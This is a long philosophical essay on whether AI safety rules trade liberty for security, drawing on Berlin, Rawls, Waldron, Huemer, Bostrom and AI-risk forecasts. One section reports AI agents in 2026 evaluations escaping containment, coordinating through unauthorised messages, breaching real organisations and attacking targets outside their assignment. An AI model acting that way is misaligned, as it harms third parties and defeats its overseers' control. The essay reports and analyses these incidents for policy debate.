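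Ball and Patel saw the same conduct by the Department of War but disagree about what would restrain it. Ball hopes that officials with a limited role will be less inclined to seize a larger one. But a limited role could also give an agency the staff and inside knowledge to seek more power. There is little direct evidence either way, since the United States has had no federal safety statute of the kind Ball wants. The private institutions he proposes would also need supervision. An inspector who depends on the companies for fees, or on an agency for accreditation, may do what they want.

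### Is predictable force enough?

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the institute that Soares leads, would use far more force than Ball would. In *Only Law Can Prevent Extinction* (2026), he proposes an international treaty to halt the growth of AI capabilities before anyone creates a superintelligence. Its members would gather the specialised chips for large AI models into a limited number of data centres and allow their use only under international supervision. If a country built an unsupervised data centre and diplomacy failed, the members would destroy it with conventional weapons.

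Yudkowsky grants the libertarian point that law rests on violence. But he distinguishes between violence that could come from anyone and violence from a few known sources, which people can predict and avoid by learning the rules. People know they can avoid prison by paying their taxes, for example, but they can't plan around a bandit. He wants the treaty's members to state their threat plainly so that they never have to carry it out. He opposes individuals attacking AI companies, which would frighten the public and leave every other company free to continue.

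Predictability makes power less arbitrary, since an official who has to follow a published rule cannot act on a whim. But a master could also publish his rules and follow them scrupulously. Yudkowsky himself mentions a peasant who has to hand over two-thirds of his harvest and can be treated unjustly even though he knows exactly what he owes. Republicans think the peasant also needs some control over the rule and a way to contest it.

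That would be difficult to arrange under Yudkowsky's treaty. Hamilton observes that republican thinkers have stressed protecting states from international domination. A country that never signed could predict an attack on its data centre, but it would have had no part in making the rule. The treaty might give such a country a hearing before an international court, although Yudkowsky assumes there may be little time for one in an emergency.

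### What would keep a regulator from dominating?

Mandatory rules always move some power to officials. Whether they reduce arbitrary power overall depends on how much discretion developers lose and how much officials gain. Legislators can influence both through the details of the law.

The law should define the conditions under which officials can intervene, so that they cannot act at will. A developer should be able to work out whether its model is covered and what test result would allow the agency to delay a release. Officials should have to give written reasons that refer to those conditions. A dishonest official can still invent reasons, but the company then has something specific to disprove. Expiry dates make it harder to keep a power after its justification has gone. If an order lapses after 30 days unless the agency justifies it again, officials cannot restrict a company indefinitely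 by default. A statute can expire too, so that legislators have to consider whether the threat is still real.

Officials act with impunity if nobody can overrule them, so a developer needs to be able to appeal a decision, first to someone who did not make it and then to an independent court. The court should hear both sides. As Patel points out, the National Security Agency's phone programme ran for years with the approval of a secret court, so a judge's approval alone is not enough. Public reporting matters because voters cannot control an agency if they don't know how many models it has stopped, or whether it has spared a favoured company. The agency can leave dangerous technical details out of its reports as long as judges and legislators can see them.

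These safeguards have drawbacks. A hazardous model might stay on sale during a long appeal, so the agency may need authority to halt sales first and defend the decision within days. Companies can also evade precise triggers, for example by training a model just below a computing threshold, so officials need some way to revise the triggers after public notice. Republican theory allows officials to use judgement as long as other people can check how they use it. Eliminating all official judgement would probably be impossible with a technology that changes this quickly.

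People exposed to the risk need safeguards as well. If only developers can appeal, an official may be sued for blocking a safe model but faces no challenge for approving a dangerous one until somebody dies. The parents in Chandler wanted a say before the cars arrived. A law could let residents, or a public body acting for them, demand reasons for an approval and challenge it in court.

People abroad are harder to protect because they can't vote in American elections and would have trouble bringing a case in American courts. Yudkowsky thinks a product that kills people on the other side of the planet is a matter for international negotiation. Without an international agreement, people abroad would have to rely on the American regulator's good will, even if it were fully accountable to Americans.

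## Is it more accurate to call the rules a trade-off between liberty and safety?

Even a regulator that follows published rules and answers to a court will sometimes stop people from doing what they want. Defenders of the trade-off justification think the regulator should then admit that those people have lost some liberty, even if the rule is right.

### Berlin on what a sacrifice costs

In *Two Concepts of Liberty* (1969), Isaiah Berlin discussed whether he should give up some of his own freedom to reduce inequality or widespread misery. He thought the sacrifice might be right, and that he should feel guilty if he were never willing to make it. But he wrote that "a sacrifice is not an increase in what is being sacrificed". A gain in justice, happiness or peace may make up for the lost freedom, "but the loss remains". He thought it was confused to say that some other kind of freedom, such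 as "social" or "economic" freedom, had increased instead.

A legislator who calls safety a higher form of liberty makes the same mistake. Doing so hides the loss of liberty that gives officials a reason to look for a milder rule.

Berlin's argument is still compatible with the protective justification, because he accepted that the state must sometimes curtail some people's freedom to secure other people's. He quoted the saying "Freedom for the pike is death for the minnows". He thought a sacrifice of liberty was an absolute loss only if it did not materially increase the liberty of others. A rule that prevents an epidemic may therefore leave people freer overall, even though the developer and its customers are less free. Anyone defending the rule honestly would mention both effects.

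A Kantian could object that a developer loses nothing when the state stops it from doing something it had no right to do. The disagreement is partly about what "liberty" means. For Berlin, liberty depends on what other people prevent someone from doing, so a kidnapper in prison is less free even if he deserves to be there. One can accept that the developer loses liberty in Berlin's sense and still agree with Kant that it has no complaint.

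### A frontier between security and liberty

The law professors Eric Posner and Adrian Vermeule defined the trade-off more precisely in *Terror in the Balance* (2007), a defence of executive power in emergencies. According to the excerpts in Opinio Juris' *Online Symposium* (2007), they pictured a frontier on which any increase in security requires a decrease in liberty, and vice versa. Suppose two AI safety rules would prevent the same number of deaths, but one delays each model by two weeks and the other by a year. A government that uses the slower rule is not on the frontier, because it could give people more liberty without making them less safe. Posner and Vermeule thought a government should choose the point on the frontier with the greatest total benefit, and move along the frontier as threats change.

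They assumed a government that makes no systematic errors, aims at the welfare of the whole population, and is as willing to restore liberty after an emergency as to restrict it during one. They also wanted judges to uphold any emergency measure with a rational basis, because judges know less than the government about security.

Posner and Vermeule considered three reasons to distrust governments in emergencies. Officials may panic, but they replied that fear can also overcome inertia and that judges panic too. A majority may sacrifice a minority's liberty for its own security, but it could equally demand too much liberty. Emergency powers may outlast the emergency, but they found no evidence of this pattern in the history of American security policy. Benjamin Davis, a reader of the symposium, responded by asking whether he should tell this to the next person the government tortured.

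In *The Unbalanced Imagery of Anti-Terrorism Policy*, Stuart Macdonald (2009) doubted that governments are usually on the frontier, where more safety requires less liberty. As many as nine million shipping containers entered the United States in 2004, and officials did not inspect 95% of them. Inspecting more would have cost money but hardly reduced civil liberty. In Britain, a 2001 law let the government detain foreign terrorism suspects indefinitely without trial, but it did not detain British suspects this way. The House of Lords ruled against the power in 2004. Baroness Hale reasoned that if the state did not need to lock up its own nationals, it could not need to lock up foreigners.

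Vermeule (2014), in *Security and Liberty*, answered that such cases are consistent with the theory, which does not require every policy to be on the frontier. He is right, but this makes the theory less useful to a government that wants to restrict something. Before the government can say that safety required a loss of liberty, it has to show that a smaller loss would not have achieved the same safety. The June export controls on Anthropic's models may fail this test, since the Commerce Department lifted them in return for promises from the company. If those promises were enough on June 30, they might have been enough on June 12, and customers need not have lost anything. The department could reply that the company would not have made the promises without the controls.

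The argument for judicial deference applies to emergencies, but a permanent duty to test new models is not an emergency measure, and courts usually have time to hear both sides.

Some rules involve no choice between liberty and safety. Josette Daemen (2022), in *Freedom, security, and the COVID-19 pandemic*, considers it misguided to treat the two as a zero-sum game. A freedom reduces security only if using it risks some damage and people are inclined to use it. Standing close to a stranger, for example, was far less dangerous before the pandemic. Freedom can also increase security, as when Illinois protects safety staff who report a danger. Berlin would still count the employer's lost power to silence them as a loss of liberty, but the public does not give up its own freedom for safety.

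### Waldron's objections to balancing

After the attacks of September 11, 2001, American politicians often called for a new balance between liberty and security. The legal philosopher Jeremy Waldron criticised this language in a 2003 article, which Tamar Meisels (2005) discusses in *How Terrorism Upsets Liberty*.

Waldron pointed out that many philosophers do not weigh rights like other interests. For Rawls, Dworkin and Nozick, a gain in general welfare cannot normally outweigh a right, though protecting other people's rights sometimes can. This view does little for most developers, because releasing a commercial product is probably not a basic liberty. It does more for users, since a small increase in public convenience could not justify a rule that let officials read everyone's conversations with a model. The people at risk can also appeal to rights, since personal security may be one.

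Waldron thinks some rights should not be weighed against safety. In *Torture, Terror, and Trade-Offs* (Waldron, 2010), he argues that a community may not do certain things to protect itself, even when people think them necessary. Torture is his main example. By this standard, the police could not torture an engineer to find out where she had sent stolen model weights, however dangerous the model was.

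Talk of balancing "our" liberty against "our" security can also hide the fact that some people lose liberty while others gain security. After 2001, the new restrictions in the United States fell more heavily on foreign residents than on citizens, and Waldron expected further ones to affect Arabs most. He warned against trading "the liberties of the few against the security of the majority". The June controls raise the same concern because they singled out foreign nationals. Following Baroness Hale's reasoning, one could ask why an American engineer could safely use a model that her foreign colleague could not. The government might answer, for example, that a foreign state could put pressure on the colleague, but it would need evidence.

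A developer's loss of liberty is usually easier to justify than a user's, because the developer profits from the activity that creates the risk. A user such as a biologist wrongly denied access by an identity check has endangered nobody.

Waldron also worried that less liberty for citizens means more power for the state, which is "always and endemically liable to abuse". A calculation that leaves out the chance of abuse will therefore understate the harm of restrictions.

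Finally, restricting liberty may not improve security. Waldron did not think a government could justify restricting people's rights just to look active or to calm an angry public. New York's disclosure statement, which consists mostly of names and addresses, may do little for safety, but it also restricts freedom very little. A mandatory test for dangerous knowledge would be a more serious case if anyone could already get that knowledge from a model with published weights, because the test would delay a product and protect hardly anyone.

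But it is hard to say when a reassuring rule is merely symbolic. In a later essay, *Safety and security*, Waldron argues that security involves more than physical safety. A person who survives a year of constant terror turned out to be safe but was not secure. People need assurance in advance so that they can make plans, and fear is part of their insecurity. A public test might therefore do some good even if the model was harmless all along. Waldron adds that governments should be wary of pandering to exaggerated fears, because some people might calm down only if the state locked up every young Muslim man. For AI, a reasonable condition is that the test could have detected a dangerous model, since a test that every model passes gives people no good reason to feel reassured.

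Meisels, like Waldron, questions the image of balance, but she proposes a social contract in its place. She argues that people accept a government in order to be safe and that liberty requires personal safety, so the two should not be weighed against each other. Like Shue's argument, this works better for basic security than for small improvements in it, and asking how much freedom people must give up for the next improvement is still asking about a trade-off. Benjamin Wittes (2016) observes in *Against A Crude Balance* that the metaphor of balance persists even in attempts to reject it.

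### Can anyone measure total freedom?

To find out whether a rule increases liberty overall, a legislature would have to compare the freedom it protects with the freedom it removes. In *A Measure of Freedom* (1999), the philosopher Ian Carter argued that such comparisons are possible in principle. He starts from freedoms to perform particular physical actions. As Daemen explains, theorists of this kind count the options people have, whether or not they use them. A man is not free to leave a room if someone would lock the only door the moment he tried, even if he happily stays.

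Carter also considers which actions a person can perform together. A mugger who demands "your money or your life" leaves his victim free to keep either one, but not both. New York's fine works similarly. A large developer can still refuse to publish a safety framework, but then it cannot be sure of keeping the million dollars.

Carter argues that freedom has value beyond the value of the options people already know they want. This helps to explain why losing a general-purpose model matters even to customers who cannot list everything they would have done with it. A regulator also cannot show that a ban took away nothing of value by finding that few people miss the model. Berlin had to correct his early definition of liberty for a similar reason. Mises Daily quotes him admitting that, if freedom depended on satisfied desires, he could make people freer by conditioning them to want less.

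The philosopher Charles Taylor objected to measuring freedom by counting the actions a state prevents in *What's Wrong with Negative Liberty* (1979). Communist Albania had abolished religion, but it also had few traffic lights. Londoners could worship as they liked, though most seldom or never went to church, and traffic lights stopped them many times a day. By that count, Albania might be the freer country. Most people find this absurd because the freedom to worship matters more than the freedom to drive through a junction.

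One can answer that a ban on religion prevents far more actions than it first appears to, including meetings, publications and journeys. Carter also separates how much freedom someone has from how valuable that freedom is, but a legislature needs to know the value. A letter-writing model makes billions of different letters possible and a ballot paper may offer only four choices, yet few people would give up the vote to keep the model. Any useful total must therefore give some freedoms more weight than others. Those weights are moral judgements, like Rawls's judgements about the significance of different liberties, so a legislature cannot leave them to statisticians.

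### When does a rule increase expected liberty?

Suppose a legislature has agreed on rough weights. A safety rule then increases expected liberty only if

*p* × *L* > *q* × *A* + *C*.

Here *p* is how much the rule reduces the chance of a catastrophe, and *L* is the liberty that people would lose in a catastrophe. The rule also adds a chance *q* that the state will abuse its new power, in which case people would lose *A*. They lose *C* for certain by complying with the rule.

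In an invented example, Vector, the science model, has a 1 in 10,000 chance each year of helping someone start an epidemic. The unit is one person's full freedom for one year. If the epidemic killed a million people and each lost 40 years, *L* would be 40 million. A two-week test that halved the risk would make *p* 1 in 20,000, so the expected gain is 2,000 years of freedom. If ten million users each lose a thousandth of their freedom during the two-week delay, *C* is about 385 years.

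Now suppose an abusive government could use the testing agency to take away a tenth of the freedom of 300 million people for ten years. *A* is then 300 million, and the result depends on *q*.

| Added chance of abuse each year | Expected loss from abuse | Net change in liberty |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in a million | 300 | +1,315 |
| 5 in a million | 1,500 | +115 |
| 6 in a million | 1,800 | −185 |
| 10 in a million | 3,000 | −1,385 |

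The test would increase liberty if the chance of abuse were five in a million, but reduce it if the chance were six in a million. No political scientist could measure such a small difference. The other figures are uncertain too. If an abusive government would take away a fifth of people's freedom, the test would reduce liberty at any chance of abuse above about 2.7 in a million.

The formula is still useful for comparing versions of a law. Allowing appeals to an independent court might lower *q* much more than it raises *C*. If a statute also removed broad powers that officials already have, *q* could be negative, and the law would then protect people from both the model and the state. A legislature might learn more by asking how to make abuse less likely than by arguing over its exact probability.

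The total also doesn't show who gains and who loses, which is Waldron's question. Foreign engineers could lose all access to a model even if the total were positive. A negative total doesn't prove that a rule is wrong, either. At six in a million, the test reduces expected liberty but still prevents 50 expected deaths in a year, and death is bad for more reasons than lost liberty. A legislature could reasonably adopt the test while admitting that it takes away more liberty than it protects. It would then be justifying the test as a trade-off, which avoids the confusion Berlin objected to.

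### Would survival require surveillance?

The trade-off looks much worse if only constant surveillance could prevent a catastrophe. In *The Case for Tyranny* (2020), Michael Huemer presents this possibility as the basis of the one argument against libertarianism that he finds hard to answer. Despite his deliberately colourful title, he sees an interesting argument only for a very intrusive state, not for concentration camps or for banning criticism of the government.

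Huemer argues that technology tends to become more powerful and cheaper, and that people can use almost any of it to do harm. Aeroplanes carry passengers quickly because they hold a great deal of energy, which is also why the hijackers of 2001 could use them as weapons. If these trends continue, a single person will eventually be able to destroy everything at little cost. This would be fatal even if few people are wicked, because somebody among eight billion will want to do it.

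Suppose everyone had this ability and each person had a one-in-a-billion chance of using it in a given year. On average, eight people would try every year. For humanity to have an even chance of lasting a century, each person's annual chance would have to be below about one in a trillion.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom develops a similar idea in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019). He compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most balls so far have been beneficial or mixed, but one might be black, a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. Nuclear weapons are hard to make, but Bostrom asks what would have happened if anyone could have made one from common materials. His hypothesis is that technology will at some point make devastation extremely likely unless the world becomes much better at preventing individual crimes and at cooperating internationally.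 As an extreme remedy, he describes a system in which everyone constantly wears cameras and microphones, and AI monitors the recordings for signs of a dangerous project. He does not claim to have proved the hypothesis, and he acknowledges that such a system could make despotism easier.

Huemer invited his readers to suggest something better. One replied that the state has been the best tool for destroying whole peoples, so strengthening it may increase the danger. Huemer agreed about the danger but pointed out that this objection leaves no way to stop an individual attacker. He would monitor officials as well as citizens. Another reader suggested making suppliers liable for how customers use their products, which would give suppliers a reason to check buyers carefully. That would help less against extinction than against ordinary attacks, because nobody would be left to sue. Others hoped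 that education or genetic changes might make people less violent. Huemer answered that culture already makes murder rare, but that this is not enough if every murderer could kill everyone.

Another reader argued that the end of privacy would not be tyranny, because hunter-gatherers had no privacy. But a hunter-gatherer's neighbours could not search years of recordings, and he could watch them as easily as they watched him. A modern citizen could hardly watch an intelligence agency in return. Waldron's account of security gives another reason for doubt. He thinks people want to protect their way of life as well as their bodies, so someone who stays alive by spending much of her time in a sealed room is not secure. By the same reasoning, someone who is afraid to say anything unusual near a microphone may not be secure either.

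The formula gives a rough idea of how large the danger would have to be to justify constant monitoring. If monitoring took away a tenth of the freedom of 8.2 billion people, they would lose the equivalent of 820 million years of freedom every year. In an extinction, the same people would lose about 40 years each, or 328 billion years in total. Monitoring would therefore have to reduce the annual risk of extinction by at least a quarter of a percentage point, even if no official ever abused it.

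Huemer would also count future people. He estimates that about 100 trillion more people could live if humanity lasted another million years at its present size. Counting their freedom lowers the required reduction in risk from a quarter of a percentage point to about one in ten million. But a permanent dictatorship would harm future people too. If it took away half their freedom, monitoring would reduce expected liberty whenever it raised the risk of dictatorship by more than twice as much as it lowered the risk of extinction. Counting future people therefore makes both dangers far more important and does not automatically favour monitoring.

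Neither Huemer nor Bostrom shows that current AI requires anything like this. Huemer's first suggestion, controlling only the most dangerous technologies, has worked so far because there have been few of them. Frontier training still takes place in large data centres owned by a few companies, so inspectors can watch those companies without watching everybody. People who care about liberty therefore have a reason to support narrow rules early. If anyone could one day download a model that could design a pandemic, the state would have no small group left to regulate, and the only effective rules might be the ones Huemer fears.

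### Losses that are not losses of liberty

Delaying a model can deprive people of benefits as well as freedom. In *Rules for Robots*, written for the Competitive Enterprise Institute, a free-market advocacy group, James Broughel lists possible gains from AI in medical diagnosis, drug discovery, personal tutoring and road safety. He says proposals for licences and new agencies have too little evidence behind them, but agrees that existential risks deserve priority if they prove large enough.

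On Berlin's account, many of these gains are not gains in liberty. He held that someone who cannot read because he is blind lacks an ability, not political freedom. If a safety rule delayed a model that could read him his post, the rule would interfere with his freedom to buy the model, but his greater loss would be the help with reading.

Although such losses are not losses of liberty, defenders of the protective justification cannot consistently ignore them when lives are at stake. They count deaths from an epidemic because dead people cannot exercise their liberties, and the same is true of patients who die waiting for a drug. Suppose Vector would help discover a drug that saves 1,000 people a year, and the two-week test delays the drug by two weeks. About 38 patients would die because of the delay, while the test would prevent 50 expected deaths from an epidemic in the first year. If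 the drug would save 2,000 people a year, about 77 would die because of the delay, and the test would do more harm than good in that year. The test might still be worthwhile in the long run, because the delay happens once and the lower risk of an epidemic could last for years.

Economic losses are different, since a Rawlsian may refuse to trade a seriously threatened basic liberty for higher incomes. But incomes still matter, and a legislature that counted only liberty would overlook them. If two tests protected everyone's liberties equally well and one also put thousands of people out of work, that legislature would have little reason to prefer the test that spared the jobs.

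## How much evidence and agreement does compulsion require?

A legislature needs some idea of how likely an epidemic is before it can compare the people who might die in it with the patients who might die waiting for a drug. Well-informed people's estimates of how likely the worst AI disasters are differ more than a hundredfold. The legislature cannot avoid a decision by waiting for them to agree, because leaving developers alone is also a decision. Whatever it decides will affect people who think its estimate is wrong.

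### Rawls's standard of evidence

In section 34 of *A Theory of Justice* (revised edition, 1999), Rawls allowed the state to limit liberty of conscience only if there is a "reasonable expectation" that public order will otherwise suffer. This expectation must rest on evidence and reasoning that everyone can accept, such as ordinary observation and uncontroversial science. The damage must also be "reasonably certain or imminent". A mere possibility is not enough, and in some cases even a probability is not.

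Rawls had different reasons for these two demands. He wanted shared evidence because a state that coerced people on any other basis would privilege some citizens' views over others'. Thomas Aquinas defended executing heretics by arguing that corrupting the faith is worse than counterfeiting money. John Locke would not tolerate atheists because he thought nobody could rely on them to keep the peace. Rawls thought both were wrong, but experience could have corrected only Locke, because Aquinas's premise was a matter of faith.

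The demand for near-certainty reflects the special importance of liberty of conscience, so it does not apply to commercial training. On economic and social policy, Rawls expected reasonable people to disagree, and he thought that often the most we can say of a law is that it is "at least not clearly unjust". A legislature therefore need not be reasonably certain of disaster to require a two-week test, though it would need that certainty to let officials read people's religious conversations with a model.

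Forecasts of AI catastrophe have trouble meeting even the demand for shared evidence. The forecasters reason from analogies, trends and theories of how training works, not from faith. But in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Soares argue that an AI weak enough to test safely operates "under a different regime" from one that could kill everyone, according to Kraus's review, *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions* (2025). If they are right, years of good behaviour by weaker models would hardly count against their forecast, and the decisive observation would come too late for anyone to use. A doubter then has few ways to show that the forecast is wrong, which is uncomfortably close to Rawls's complaint about Aquinas.

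But nobody can have experience of human extinction, so a state that required experience before acting could never prevent it. Rawls faced a similar problem when he discussed a religious sect that would abolish other people's liberty if it could. He thought citizens should tolerate the sect while the constitution is secure, but a sect might grow too fast for free institutions to moderate it, and he did not think philosophy alone could resolve that dilemma. He did not expect people to "stand idly by while others destroy the basis of their existence", and he thought they could act if they believed "sincerely and with reason" that they were in danger. This lower standard seems to suit a fast-moving technology better, although AI developers, unlike the sect, do not intend to take away anyone's liberty.

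### The precautionary principle

Environmental lawyers have argued for decades about how to act before the evidence is complete. The Rio Declaration, which governments adopted at the 1992 Earth Summit, contains a weak form of the *precautionary principle*. It says that a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures against threats of serious or irreversible damage. The Wingspread Statement, which a group of scientists and activists issued in 1998, is stronger. It calls for precautions whenever an activity threatens health or the environment, even if nobody has fully established cause and effect, and it puts the burden of proof on whoever proposes the activity.

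In *Laws of Fear* (2005), the law professor Cass Sunstein accepted the weak form of the precautionary principle but argued that the strong form forbids every option, including the precautions themselves. A country that gives up nuclear power for fear of an accident may burn more coal, and polluted air kills people too. Similarly, banning an AI model that might help someone start an epidemic could deprive scientists of a tool for stopping one. Sunstein thought people overlook this problem because some dangers are easier to picture than others.

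The philosopher Daniel Steel answered this objection in *Philosophy and the Precautionary Principle* (2015). He pointed out that a usable version of the principle has to specify how serious the harm must be, how good the evidence must be, and which precaution follows. The precaution must also be proportional, which first requires that it be consistent, meaning that the same version of the principle does not also forbid it. It must also be efficient, so the state should prefer the consistent precaution with the least harmful side effects.

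Suppose a legislature requires precautions whenever there is a scientifically plausible account of how a model could cause a catastrophe. A two-week test passes Steel's first condition, because nobody has a plausible account of how the test would cause a catastrophe. Constant surveillance of everyone probably fails it, since it could plausibly lead to a permanent dictatorship. The second condition, like Posner and Vermeule's theory, favours the shorter of two equally effective tests.

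Steel's version works only if the standard of evidence is reasonably demanding. If any imagined catastrophe counts as plausible, someone will claim that the two-week test could lead to one, perhaps by letting a hostile country overtake the United States, and Sunstein's objection will apply again. Sunstein supported special precautions against catastrophes whose probability nobody can estimate, as long as governments consider the precautions' costs and the risks they create. He and Steel therefore disagree more about whether to call this the precautionary principle than about what to do.

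### What AI agents did in 2026

The best evidence about AI risk comes from harmful events that have already happened. Between July 11 and 13, 2026, OpenAI agents taking part in a cybersecurity evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR, an organisation that measures what AI systems can do, reported in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* (August 2026) that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of them had joined the attack. Hugging Face disclosed the breach on July 16, but OpenAI did not discover its own agents' likely role until July 20, according to its *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (August 2026).

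On July 30, Anthropic disclosed that three of its models had breached three real organisations during misconfigured evaluations, some as early as April. Code from one of the models ran on 15 systems, according to Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (July 2026). The Institute for Law & AI (LawAI, 2026) reports that Meta and the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models, also announced serious failures to contain AI agents that summer.

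These incidents easily satisfy Rawls's demand for shared evidence, because the companies admit the central facts. The incidents do not show that AI agents want to hurt people. METR thought the agents that attacked Hugging Face were mainly trying to understand how the evaluation's scorer worked. But a legislature can see, without knowing the agents' motives, that a leading developer lost control of hundreds of agents and took about a week to find out.

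### What tests have measured

Tests can reveal a danger before it harms anyone, but their results require more interpretation. The Next Web's *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (September 2026) reports that the AI Security Institute tested an early version of OpenAI's flagship model with its cyber safeguards switched off. The model completed an unrequested attack on targets outside its assignment in 29.2% of the simulated runs, compared with 6.3% for an older model, GPT-5.6 Sol. These rates don't predict how often this would happen in ordinary use, where the safeguards are on, but the increase is a good reason to test the next model.

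Test results also go out of date quickly. In *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (May 2026), the institute measured tasks by how long they take a skilled person, and estimated that the length of task AI models can complete 80% of the time was doubling about every 4.2 months. At that rate, models would manage tasks about seven times as long after a year, so a regulator would learn little about a new model from last year's test.

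The evidence about biology is weaker. In *System Card: Claude Fable 5 & Claude Mythos 5* (June 2026), Anthropic said that Mythos 5 without safeguards could significantly help well-resourced attackers, but judged that it had not crossed the company's threshold for novel chemical or biological weapons. Anthropic was assessing its own product, and even an independent test of a model's advice could not show officials how many people would want to use that advice for an attack, or how many of them could make it work in a laboratory.

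### Forecasts of extinction and their critics

Forecasts of extinction are the least certain evidence. In a 2022 tournament run by the Forecasting Research Institute, AI specialists gave a median estimate of a 3% chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100. The median among superforecasters, people with excellent records of predicting nearer events, was 0.38%. Katja Grace and colleagues surveyed 2,778 AI researchers for *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024). The median estimate of the chance of extinction or a similarly severe and permanent loss of human power was 5% or 10%, depending on the wording of the question. Kraus reports that Yudkowsky once told a journalist he had a 99.5% chance of being killed by AI.

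The tournament and the survey predate the AI agents of 2026, and a good record of predicting elections does not prove that someone can predict extinction. If the risk is spread evenly over the years, the superforecasters' estimate is about 1 in 20,000 a year and the specialists' is about 1 in 2,600. Both are near the range where, on Rawls's theory, reasonable people could disagree about whether citizens are adequately secure.

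Officials would also have to choose how to combine such estimates. If one expert says 0.1% and another says 50%, the ordinary average is about 25%. Some forecasters prefer the geometric mean of the odds, which gives about 3%. Neither method is obviously wrong, so an official who wanted a particular answer could choose the method that produced it.

Kraus thinks the argument that superintelligent AI would cause human extinction depends on three open questions. One is how hard it is to *align* such an AI, or give it goals compatible with human interests. Yudkowsky and Soares compare training an AI to natural selection, which favoured survival and reproduction but produced people who crave ice cream. Kraus replies that no engineer supervised natural selection, while AI companies can pause training, test a model and change it. He also expects that today's systems could help researchers align their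 successors. Yudkowsky and Soares answer that an AI clever enough to solve alignment would already be too dangerous to trust.

He next asks whether a hostile superintelligence would succeed in defeating humanity. He argues that intelligence is not the same as power. Experiments take time, laboratories can improve their security, and cheap AI models can monitor more capable ones for signs of a plot. Finally, he expects that before anyone builds such a system, visible accidents will alarm the public and lead to new laws.

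The truth about the Hugging Face attack came out within days, which supports this last expectation. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) predicts that Congress will focus on cybersecurity partly because of such breaches. But Yudkowsky and Soares had also warned that AI agents might coordinate among themselves and exclude humans, and in July more than a thousand agents exchanged messages without permission. This does not show that a superintelligence would try to take over the world, let alone succeed. Kraus concludes that it is too early either to be confident of disaster or to declare the sceptics right, and that even a small chance of extinction is arguably too high.

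### Which evidence supports which rule?

Past incidents are enough evidence to justify a duty to report new ones. Someone who thinks superintelligence is a fantasy can still accept that officials should be told promptly when AI agents break into another company's computers. The duty imposes little burden, forbids nothing and produces better evidence for later decisions. Mackenzie Arnold of LawAI concluded from the summer's events that voluntary reports had proved insufficient.

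The state needs some reason to think that new models may have dangerous abilities nobody has noticed before it imposes a duty to test. The AI Security Institute's results provide such a reason for cyberattacks. The case is less clear for biology, but the state cannot reasonably be expected to know the result of a test before it orders one.

To stop a particular model, officials need evidence about that model. The FRONTIER Act, a bill before Congress, would let the Secretary of Commerce suspend a model's development or use if it "presents an imminent catastrophic risk", according to Crowell & Moring. This test is close to Rawls's standard for liberty of conscience. A demanding standard is sensible for an emergency power that officials could abuse, but applying it to routine testing would make that testing impossible. The standard might also make the emergency power useless against a model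 whose weights are already public by the time the danger looks imminent.

Only forecasts can justify a general ban on superintelligence. The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced in September 2026, would bar the release of superintelligence and pause advanced AI development until a federal agency exists to protect the public. The break-ins alone do not justify the bill, because reporting, testing and better containment might prevent another. Its supporters need to show that these measures would fail against a much more capable system, and that depends on Kraus's open questions. A pause is easier to defend than a permanent ban, but this one could last indefinitely if Congress never created the agency.

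In the example of Vector, the science model, a ban needs more evidence than a test. A two-week test halves the risk of an epidemic and costs users one twenty-sixth as much as a year's ban, which eliminates the risk. The danger therefore has to be 13 times as probable to justify the ban as to justify the test, whatever value the legislature places on a life.

People who disagree about the forecasts can still agree on some preparations. Christoph Winter and Charlie Bullock propose "radical optionality", a strategy summarised by LawAI. Governments would avoid overregulation for now but quickly build the institutions, sources of information and legal powers they may need later. Winter and Bullock argue that governments cannot wait until transformative AI arrives, because this work takes years. Their plan appeals to people who are unsure about the risk, but it will not satisfy those who expect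 a catastrophe before the institutions are ready. Republicans in Pettit's sense would also object to reserve legal powers that officials could use at will.

Two authors published by LawAI, who disagree about how much to regulate AI, suggest another compromise. A safety law would take effect only once an AI system could check compliance cheaply and accurately, for instance for at most $10,000 per model and with error rates of at most 1%. This would give opponents of regulation a delay and supporters a commitment. The authors admit that a hostile administration could postpone the law by never certifying that such a system exists.

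### Who has to prove what?

The presumption in favour of liberty puts the burden of proof on the state, while the Wingspread Statement puts it on whoever proposes a risky activity. Lawyers distinguish the burden of production, which is the duty to supply evidence, from the burden of persuasion, which determines who loses if the evidence remains inconclusive. Separating the two removes part of the conflict.

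The developer should usually supply the evidence about its own model, because it has the model, the logs and the staff who understand them. A developer could benefit from not looking for dangers if ignorance always counted in its favour. But officials could also exploit uncertainty, for example by refusing to specify which tests would satisfy them.

When the evidence is inconclusive, who should bear the burden of proof depends on how serious the restriction is. If a test of a new model gives an ambiguous result, the developer can reasonably be required to spend another two weeks testing, because the delay is modest. If the state wants to keep the model off the market permanently, it should have to show that the danger is real, since no developer can prove that its model will never contribute to a disaster. The state should need even stronger evidence to restrict what people may read, say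 or publish.

Drug regulation shows how a disaster can shift the burden of proof to manufacturers. In 1937 a medicine called Elixir Sulfanilamide killed more than 100 Americans. The deaths justified a law Congress passed the next year, which required manufacturers to submit evidence of a new drug's safety before selling it. The breaches of 2026 give legislators a similar but weaker argument for requiring evidence that a developer can contain its agents, because a break-in is much less serious than a poisoning. Supporters of a ban on superintelligence cannot use this argument, because the disaster they want to prevent is human extinction, which would leave no one to pass a law afterward.

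### Who may decide when people disagree?

Public reason restricts the arguments that officials may use to justify coercion. Rawls (1997), in *The Idea of Public Reason Revisited*, applied this requirement to constitutional essentials and matters of basic justice, and asked officials to propose terms they believe other citizens, as free and equal, could reasonably accept. A senator who wants to ban superintelligence may therefore argue that it could kill people, since citizens of every religion have reason to care about that, but should not argue that only God may create minds.

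Public reason does not require everyone to agree about the probability of a disaster. Rawls thought that if officials and citizens follow public reason and still disagree, the majority's law is legitimate, even for those who preferred a different one. Public reason excludes some bad arguments, but legislators still have to settle the remaining disagreements by voting.

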